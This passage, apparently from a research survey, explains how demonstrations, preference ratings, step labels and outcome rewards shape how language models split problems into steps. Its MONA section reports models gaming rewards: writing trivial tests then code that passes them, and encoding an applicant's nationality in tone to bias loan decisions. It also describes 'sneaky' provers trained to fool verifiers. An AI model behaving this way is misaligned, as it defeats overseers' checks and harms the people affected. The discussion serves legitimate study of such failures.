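Every token has equal weight in the loss, so the 48 matters as much as an equals sign, and no term measures whether the answer is right. Other correct solutions get no credit. If the network tended to halve both numbers first, the update would make it do so less often, because raising the probability of "4 × 12" lowers the probability of the alternatives. The network therefore learns one writer's way of setting out the problem, including how finely that writer split it.

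Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which features of a demonstration matter. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the demonstrations, rather than people. After training on about 17,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 56.7% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, up from 16.7%. Training that changed fewer than 5% of the weights worked about as well. The researchers think this suggests that the model learned a pattern of reasoning and not much new knowledge.

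They then took 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each damaged set. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Solutions that end in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
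| Half of the digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 for the original model, but the four scores behind that figure average 54.2.)

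Wrong numbers in the training solutions did little damage until every digit was random, but putting the steps in the wrong order removed most of the benefit. Each step was a stretch of reasoning, longer than a single calculation, that ended where the solver backtracked or checked something. The model trained on shuffled steps copied the style of reasoning but not its order. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps from other solutions sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

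Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The random digits suggest a narrower reading. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit is still the most common one in each place, with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%, against 7% for each of the others. A network that learned these frequencies perfectly and chose the most likely digit would still calculate correctly. When all the digits are random, each has a probability of 10%, so the network can't learn the arithmetic from them. Solutions with wrong answers may also consist mostly of sound steps. So a model can learn by imitation even when the content is very noisy, as long as the noise has no pattern to learn.

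The training update is the same whoever wrote the text, so human solutions should pass on their layout in the same way. But their layout is often different, because people tend to publish the route that worked and leave out the dead ends. In another comparison, Li, Cao and colleagues trained the same model on short solutions from a public collection. Its answers to the competition problems shrank from 825 tokens to 687, and its accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, by 14.4 percentage points on one of them. When the model was trained on QwQ-32B-Preview's long solutions, its answers to the same problems grew to 15,902 tokens and its accuracy rose. The short solutions may also have been of lower quality, so length is only one possible cause.

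Models can also imitate a way of splitting a problem that doesn't fit the new one. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), when a worked example in the prompt shares many words with the new question, models often copy its intermediate steps and sometimes its conclusion. If a model were shown the baker's solution and then asked about a baker who gives away 5 rolls after the sale, copying the steps would lead it to halve the 18 again.

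### From a slight preference to a fixed style

Comparing two answers is less work than writing one, but each comparison tells the network much less. Suppose that raters see two correct answers to the baker problem. Answer A has three numbered steps and answer B is a single sentence. A reward model turns many such choices into scores. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the standard formula, in which R is an answer's score:

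P(raters choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If 60% of raters choose A, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The formula then gives R(A) − R(B) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Next, the developer trains the model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. With a weight λ on the penalty, the model maximises

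average R − λ × average of log(new probability ÷ original probability)

At the best point, R − λ × log(new ÷ original) has the same value for every answer. Otherwise the model could raise the total by moving some probability from one answer to another. It follows that

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^((R(A) − R(B)) ÷ λ)

For λ = 0.1, the multiplier is e^4.05, or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58. A model that used to write the stepwise answer half of the time would now write it 98% of the time, even though the raters were split 60 to 40. A model that wrote it 10% of the time would reach about 87%. With λ = 1, a model that started at 50% would end at 60%, which matches the raters' split.

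The calculation assumes that training reaches the best point, but real training usually stops earlier. It also assumes that every stepwise answer is worth the same 0.405 more than a plain one. Still, it explains how a mild preference can become a near-universal habit. The same thing happens with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on human preferences greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer answers in the data.

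The raters see only the text. Suppose one network computes 48, then 18, then 9, while another reaches 9 by a shortcut and then writes the same three lines. The raters give both the same rating, so the training signal doesn't directly favour either computation. The ratings might still indirectly encourage a network to compute the steps, if that is the easiest way to write convincing ones.

### Longer answers and more lists

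Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from this kind of training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions, votes on a technical forum, and synthetic preferences about conversations. Answers became longer in all three cases. For the general questions, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

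To separate length from quality, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On the general questions, only 2% of the gain remained, so the reward had risen almost entirely because the answers were longer. 27% of the gain remained on the conversations, and 53% on the forum questions, where answers were already near the length limit.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

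reward = 1 − | length ÷ target length − 1 |

On the general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On the conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have been biased towards length, but that can't fully explain these results. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text than training on the length reward did on both sets, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model pushed the trained model towards more descriptive answers instead of repetitive ones.

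Lists are closer to decomposition, because a numbered list at least looks like a problem in parts. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared answers that contained a list with the same answers without the list formatting. An unbiased judge should choose the list about half of the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 76% of the time. Of the six open models also tested, four chose it between 68.5% and 93.5% of the time, and the other two chose it about half of the time. People's choices in a public arena for comparing models also leaned towards longer answers, lists and bold text, though less strongly than GPT-4's. The evidence on people is weaker because they compared ordinary answers that differed in many ways, so some answers with lists may have been better.

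Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of biased data can make a reward model favor lists. They removed every pair with a list from a set of about 72,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. When they added artificial pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Training a language model with these reward models, even the one from the cleaned data, increased its already high use of lists and bold text.

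More recent work has found the same biases, though not always in the same direction:

- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that favour bullet points or numbered lists even where ordinary prose would suit the question better.
- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with artificial pairs. A standard reward model chose lists 92.5% of the time, and two newer training methods brought the figure close to 50%.
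- *One Bias After Another* (2026) used mathematics questions, whose answers can be short or long and equally correct. An older reward model gave higher scores to wordy answers, while some of the strongest current ones overcorrected and marked them down.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so correcting for one redirects the training pressure to the others. It also cites a case in which answers grew longer even though the scores came from a checklist of criteria, not a reward model trained on preferences. Things an answer had to contain made up 90.2% of the checklist's weight, so an answer could gain points by adding parts but rarely by leaving something out.

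An extra step in a solution makes it longer and usually adds a line break. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length and the number of paragraph breaks among the biases its method is meant to remove. Reward models with these biases would therefore score solutions with more visible steps higher, whether or not the steps helped. This may be one reason models announce their decompositions more often than people do, as in the comparison by Li, Kargupta and colleagues. This explanation is an inference, because the studies of bias counted words and list markers, not subproblems.

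### Marking single steps

Raters can give more precise feedback by judging each step. In the baker problem, they could mark the step that adds the oven's 7. Feedback on each step is called process supervision, while feedback on only the final result is called outcome supervision.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on about 7,000 school word problems with a 70-billion-weight model. For process supervision, they used human-written solutions as demonstrations and had people find the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often the solution contained a wrong step. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

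| Training | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers (%) | Wrong steps among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |

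Models trained on final answers alone got nearly as many problems right but made more mistakes in the steps. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because they come from 200 problems per model and raters sometimes disagreed. The 4.4% figure, for example, would be 0.6% if both raters had to see an error and 8.3% if only one did.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its step scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels. This may be because a wrong step is the best available sign of a wrong answer on short school problems. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

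In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a larger advantage for process supervision, using harder problems, a stronger model and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. A reward model trained to predict these labels scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. When it chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On recent exams in mathematics and science, it was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

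The training data for the two reward models were not comparable, so the researchers ran a smaller test. They replaced the human labellers with their best process reward model and trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data.

This is strong evidence that step labels help a reward model find mistakes, but much weaker evidence about how a model learns to split a problem. The researchers first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line, so a step was whatever came between line breaks. They never trained that model on the labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that the labels mostly record whether a step is correct, not whether the solver is on the right path. For example, "The oven is 7 years old" is a correct step, and only a rater who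 also considered relevance would mark it as neutral.

The scoring rule may also affect granularity. Suppose a reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, and gives every step 98%. A correct solution with 4 steps then scores 92%, and a correct one with 12 steps scores 78%. The longer solution would match the shorter one only if its steps scored about 99.3% each. This rule could therefore favor coarser steps even if human raters prefer more detail. Nobody seems to have measured this, and Lightman and colleagues describe other ways to combine the scores.

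### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, and later process reward models often do without them. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from each step several times and labels the step by how the continuations turn out. If a model has written "48 − 30 = 18" and seven of eight continuations reach 9, the step gets a good label. But the mistaken step "add the oven's 7" would also get a good label if the model usually corrected it afterwards. The label measures this model's chances of finishing from that point, not whether a person would find the step sensible. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds credit for the eventual result to the judgement of the step itself.

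When a developer trains a language model directly on such scores, the model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. *VeriGate* (2026) calls heavy reliance on process reward models problematic for this reason. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each step against a declared format for its inputs and outputs. This check is hard to exploit, but if it covers only the format, it would accept "4 × 12 = 46" because 46 is a number.

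### Approving a step for where it leads

Step labels don't stop a model from learning plans that span several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, each action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. A step can therefore pay off by making a later step easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when the result is something the developer would not want. Their method removes the credit for later rewards and adds a judgement of whether the step looks useful for the rest of the task:

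- Ordinary training favours the action with the highest (reward now + expected later rewards).
- MONA favours the action with the highest (reward now + approval now).

The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval may come from people or from a model that stands in for them, but it must not depend on what happens afterwards.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It received a high measured reward, but its code did badly on proper held-out tests. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

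A check on the baker problem would have the same weakness. "The answer is a whole number" is a correct test, and 18 passes it. Unlike MONA, ordinary training would credit the weak test with the reward for passing it.

In the other experiment with language models, people split the task to keep an applicant's nationality out of a loan decision. The model first rewrote the loan application without the nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model didn't mention nationality, but it described the same finances in a more negative tone for some nationalities, and its later decisions followed the tone. So splitting the task didn't control what information passed from one step to the next. With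 MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

This works only if the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each rewritten application by having a frozen copy of the model decide on the loan and checking the result, the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone. Step labels from sampled continuations have the same problem because they also depend on outcomes.

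MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that simply contains the tests' expected outputs. It also loses some performance, because overseers won't approve even a good plan if they can't see its point. The researchers' example is a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably split tasks only in ways its overseers recognise as sensible, though the language-model experiments had just two steps, which the researchers had fixed beforehand. In early 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, but proposed it for much more capable ones.

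### Training for readable solutions

People can rate only the steps they can follow, and training for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school word problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text, though its answers were still correct. Human judges, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

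Their remedy was a game with three roles, repeated over several rounds:

1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model, in its helpful role, earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier.
3. The same large model, in its sneaky role, earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people also found the helpful solutions easier to judge, although no person had rated them during training. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the starting model's. These solutions were correct much more often than the starting model's, but less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy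 a legibility tax.

A verifier with a thousandth of the large model's pretraining computation worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the model, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. This makes sense if the verifier stands in for a reader with limited ability, who needs the steps spelled out. The researchers did not impose any structure on the solutions or count their steps, so it is only a guess that readable solutions are also split into smaller steps.

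They suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate, readable proof that makes the answer easy to check. But the proof would be a decomposition made for the reader, and might have little to do with the steps that produced the answer.

### When people design the split

People can also decide how to divide the task and leave only the parts to the model. EleutherAI, a research group, did this with GPT-3 by putting ten worked examples in its prompt. Each example evaluated a nested expression from the inside out, as in (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, then (18 + 7) × 1 − 1, and so on. This split helped, but GPT-3 could not carry it out reliably. On the simplest expressions, it got 66% right with these examples and 15% with examples that gave only the answer. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 2%. At that level, 46% of its responses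 didn't have the right form, often because of unbalanced brackets.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, combined a fixed split with human ratings. Rating a summary of a whole novel would require reading the novel, so the researchers used a simple algorithm to cut each book into passages. GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. The prompts for later parts included summaries of earlier ones, since a passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone. At every level, people wrote summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of its outputs, without reading the whole book. The researchers estimate that collecting the data without this split would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

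The final summaries usually contained important events but often missed important details or the broader context. About 5% were as good as human-written ones. A person could trace a doubtful claim down the tree to the passage it came from.

The book-summarization work by Wu and colleagues is probably the best-known case of human feedback combined with decomposition, but the feedback didn't teach the model to decompose. Wu and colleagues distinguish between decomposing a task and responding once the answers to its parts are available, and they trained the model only to respond. Each summary was also a separate training episode, so a bad summary of the whole book provided no training signal for the summaries of its chapters. If the book had been split into passages badly, the ratings could not have corrected the splits.

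In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), from the research organisation Ought, people changed how a task was split in response to failures. A developer started with a trivial split of a question about a scientific paper, compared the results with reference answers, and looked at a record of every step to find the part that had gone wrong. They then divided that part further or adjusted it in some other way, and repeated the process. These human judgements about decomposition improved the developer's program but didn't change the model's weights, so the model would have no new habit of splitting tasks without the program.

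### Has anyone isolated the effect on decomposition?

No published experiment appears to train otherwise identical models with and without human feedback and measure how they split problems. The closest experiments reward decomposition directly, and most don't use human judgement.

| Work | What the model learns to produce | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) | Splits of a program into parts | How easily and quickly people can repair the program with the split's help |
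| *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024) | Sub-questions for school word problems | Ratings of usefulness by ChatGPT |
| *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models improve Complex Reasoning* (2023) | Subproblems for a second model to solve | Automatic scores |

The work on competitive programming comes closest, because its feedback measures how useful a split is to a person. But a split that helps someone repair a program may not be the one that helps a model write it. The automatic scores in the 2023 work show how much the choice of measure matters. One is the share of things mentioned in the question that also appear in the subproblems, so in the baker example, a split that ignored the oven could score lower.

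So the effect of human feedback on decomposition has to be inferred from other findings. Models trained to imitate solutions copy their layout, as the shuffled demonstrations show, and ratings of whole answers favour length and lists, which probably leads models to write more visible steps. These findings don't show whether imitation or ratings change which subproblems a model chooses, or what it computes in a forward pass.

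Researchers could test directly whether raters reward decomposition or only its appearance by training two copies of a base model on ratings of answers to the same questions. For one copy, raters would compare answers in their usual form. For the other, they would compare answers of matched length with line breaks, lists and announcements of a plan removed. The researchers would then draw the dependency graph of each model's solutions to new problems. If both copies used more subproblems than the base model, raters would be rewarding decomposition itself. If only the copy trained on the usual form wrote more steps, and its graphs stayed the same as the base model's, they would be rewarding the appearance of decomposition.

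## What rewards for correct answers teach

A developer can also score answers automatically, using only an outcome reward. For the baker problem, a program gives 1 point for an answer of 9 and 0 for anything else. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model writes its own training examples, and nobody reads the steps.

### From eight attempts to one update

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which follows four steps for each question.

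1. The model writes several solutions to the question, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ.
2. A program gives each solution a reward.
3. Each solution gets a weight, which depends on how it did compared with the others: weight = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The update raises the probability of every token in the solutions with positive weights and lowers it in those with negative weights, in proportion to the weight.

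If a model makes 8 attempts at the baker problem and 2 reach the correct answer, 9, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were correct, its weight would be +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all 8 were correct or all 8 wrong, the rewards would be identical and the question would have no effect.

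Training on demonstrations raises the probability of each token in a solution. GRPO does the same to the model's own solutions, except that the weight can be negative, which lowers the probability. Every token in a solution gets the same weight, so an unnecessary step in a correct attempt gets +1.73. If a wrong attempt calculates 48 and 18 correctly but forgets to halve, its correct 48 gets −0.58. Much of this misassigned credit averages out over many attempts, because a correct 48 appears more often in solutions that reach 9.

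The same arithmetic determines which ways of splitting a problem spread. Suppose the model writes out steps in half of its attempts and is right 40% of the time, and answers at once in the other half and is right 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 25%, so the weights are still about +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The attempts with steps get an average weight of 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35, and the direct answers get about −0.35, so the model learns to write out steps more often. If both approaches succeeded equally often, each would have an average weight of zero, even if every teacher preferred one of them. A split that no person would choose spreads just as a familiar one does if it leads to more correct answers.

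A reward can reinforce a way of splitting a task only if the model sometimes tries it. If a model has a 0.1% chance of trying a certain split in any attempt, the split turns up in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts. The reward selects among habits the model already shows at least occasionally, and most of those come from pretraining.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The purest well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards directly from a base model, without first training it on demonstrations. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million solutions. The reward had two equal parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between markers before the answer. It didn't depend on what the model wrote between those markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because models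 tend to exploit them in long training runs.

Guo and colleagues report that, during training, the share of problems from a 2024 high-school mathematics competition that R1-Zero solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions became much longer. The number of words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", grew five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more common after step 8,000.

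DeepSeek describes this as a model developing advanced strategies by itself, but its report supports a more modest reading. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in accuracy and length to that change. The late rise of "wait" may have the same cause. The base model was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The word list measures reflection, not how many subproblems R1-Zero used or how they depended on one another, so the report gives little evidence about whether the model's decomposition changed.

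### The Countdown experiments

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked at decomposition more directly, using the number game Countdown, in which the player combines a few numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. One way to find this is to work backwards from 32, which is 8 × 4, and then make 8 from the other three numbers.

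The researchers trained two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with rewards for solving such puzzles. They used PPO, an older method related to GRPO that compares each attempt with a second network's prediction instead of the group's average. Both models solved few puzzles at first. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's solutions became much longer and more accurate. It ended at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%.

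To explain the difference, GPT-4o-mini labelled four behaviours in the models' text: verification, backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting and backward chaining.

Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before the training with rewards. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to give Llama the behaviours it lacked before the training with rewards began. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show chosen behaviours. In another, they used 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text that another model had rewritten as worked solutions. The table shows how Llama did on Countdown after the same training with rewards.

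| What Llama learned from first | Result after training with rewards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Solutions that show all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Solutions that show the behaviours but reach wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30% to 35% |
| Web text chosen for the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
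| Web text with few of the behaviours | Little improvement |

The test with placeholder tokens rules out extra length alone as the explanation. It makes sense that examples with wrong solutions helped too, since they only had to get Llama to try the behaviours, and the reward could then reinforce the attempts that succeeded. This is good causal evidence for two small models on one game. The researchers expect the principle to hold elsewhere but think the useful behaviours will depend on the task.

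The rewards didn't favour decomposition in particular. When the examples had shown all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. When the examples had paired backtracking with only subgoal setting or only backward chaining, that second behaviour persisted.

Countdown may not reward planning much. Four numbers can form 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing brackets), many of them equivalent. A model can do well by trying many of them and noticing when one works, without choosing a subgoal. The labels also cover only what a model writes. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one expression after another until one was right. It must still have compared each result with the target, but this checking was harder to see in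 the text. A model could likewise stop writing down its subgoals while still using them.

### New skills or better timing

If a base model already has the behaviours, the rewards might mainly teach it when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by trying to rebuild trained reasoning models from their base models.

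The researchers first used a small network to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into between 5 and 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The network sorted them using the model's activations, without a predefined list of categories, and a language model then named the groups. For each category, the researchers learned a vector (a list of numbers). Adding it to the base model's activations pushed the base model towards that kind of sentence.

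Then they ran both models on new problems. The base model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers checked which category was most active in the reasoning model and added the matching vector to the base model. They measured success as

gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

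On school word problems, one base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5% without steering and 95.5% with it. The reasoning model trained from it scored 97.2%, so steering recovered about 94% of the gap. Over three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for four models trained with outcome rewards and 11% for four trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For the models trained with outcome rewards, the researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. When they chose the category at random, recovery on two of these models fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

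Venhoff and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards mostly teach a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The claim about rewards has solid support for small models. The claim about imitation is less certain, and the researchers acknowledge that recovery may have been low for the models trained by imitation because their vectors were poor.

Even the first half needs qualification. On the two sets of competition problems, recovery was 83% or more for the two smallest models trained with rewards but only 49% to 60% for the two largest, leaving roughly half of what the largest models had learned unexplained. The reasoning model also had to run alongside the base model and choose every intervention. Choosing among 15 categories conveys almost 4 bits, so 100 interventions could convey nearly 400 bits, far more than needed to specify a final answer. There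 is no sign that the vectors encoded answers this way, but the small number of interventions doesn't prove that they supplied only timing.

All four models trained with rewards also came from the Qwen2.5 family. Gandhi and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 base model showed the behaviours, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly lacked them. The title's claim about base models may therefore hold for those whose pretraining included enough of this kind of reasoning.

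### When the reward depends on the parts

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which subproblem went wrong, but a developer can find out by scoring each subproblem. This is easy in formal mathematics, because a program called a proof assistant checks every line and can verify an intermediate claim as reliably as the theorem. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a prover can set one subgoal for even n and another for odd n. The theorem follows once both are proved.

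Splitting a proof into subgoals can save a lot of search. A prover with a 10% chance of proving each of five subgoals needs about 100,000 attempts to prove all five at once, but only about 50 attempts at single subgoals if it can keep each proof it finds.

To train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, DeepSeek had a large general model sketch each proof as a series of intermediate claims, which a smaller prover then proved one at a time. The completed proofs became demonstrations for the new model to learn from. In the training with rewards that followed, the model earned reward for proofs that the checker accepted, and early on it lost some if it left out claims from the sketch. Early in training, the reward therefore favoured both a correct proof and one particular decomposition, which came from a model trained largely on human writing.

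Most tasks have no proof assistant, so the developer needs another way to divide credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attempts at a science experiment in a text-based game. Both earn a reward of 0.4. In one, the model fails to gather everything it needs, and in the other it gathers the right objects but misreads the results. GRPO gives both attempts the same weight and applies it to all their tokens, so it can't credit the second attempt for gathering the right objects.

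Their method uses a fixed list of subtasks for each kind of task. The model grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on each subtask and names the turn that decided how the subtask went. These grades divide the reward:

share for a subtask = reward × (its grade − 1) ÷ (sum of all grades − number of subtasks)

Suppose a task has two subtasks, gathering and interpreting. The first attempt is graded 1 for gathering and 5 for interpreting, and the second is graded 5 and 1. The first attempt's shares of the reward are then 0 for gathering and 0.4 for interpreting, and the second's are the reverse. Each subtask averages 0.2, so the second attempt is 0.2 above average on gathering and 0.2 below on interpreting. The method concentrates the positive credit around the turn that decided the gathering and the negative credit around the turn that decided the interpretation. The shares always add up to the reward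 from the game, so a model can't increase its total reward by grading itself generously, though it can still misplace the credit.

With a 4-billion-weight model, the method scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld, a game of simulated experiments that takes about 30 turns, and 9.8 points higher on a grid game in which the player must avoid holes. When the model answered questions with a search tool or wrote research reports, the differences were within the noise. Terzolo and colleagues argue that these shorter tasks gave the method few differences between subtasks to pick out, because the subtasks in an attempt tended to go well or badly together.

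Part of the gain may come from letting the model reflect on its worst attempts and retry them, which plain GRPO doesn't do. The confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs. People also wrote the lists of subtasks, which took several tries for each task. On ScienceWorld, for example, breaking the experiment into subgoals was one of the six subtasks, with a fifth of the total weight. The improvement is evidence that a human-written split can help assign credit, but it doesn't show that a model would find the same split under an ordinary outcome reward.

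Length penalties can instead discourage a model from writing out steps. Some developers subtract a little reward for each token, and under GRPO even a tiny penalty can have a strong effect. Suppose all 8 attempts at the baker problem are correct, but 2 answer directly while 6 write out the same three steps. Without a penalty, every weight is zero. With one, the short answers get +1.73 each and the longer ones −0.58, however small the penalty is, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the 8 rewards. The model would write out fewer steps on problems it already solves, until dropping a step began to make some answers wrong. Terzolo and colleagues divide by the standard deviation across a whole batch of questions, which would keep the effect of a small penalty small.

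### Drift away from human writing

The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers became hard for people to follow. Guo and colleagues report that the output of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought.

The developers dealt with this when they made the released model, DeepSeek-R1. They had another model rewrite correct, readable solutions by R1-Zero in a more human-friendly style and translate any mixed-language passages into the language of the question. Then they trained on the results and added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. Later they also removed solutions with mixed languages or very long paragraphs. The conversational tone of R1's reasoning is therefore partly a design choice, and it also affects the many models trained on R1's outputs.

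Making the reasoning readable seems to have lowered some scores. An early version trained on the rewritten solutions solved 59.0% of a set of competition problems, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of that dataset, and the final R1 recovered to 79.8%. On a Chinese olympiad, however, the final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero, at 78.8% against 88.1%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the text in one language, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

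These are the developer's own figures, and independent measurements only partly agree. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted switches between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch (%) | Tokens not in Chinese (%) |
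|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Demonstrations and human feedback | 8.8 | 0.23 |
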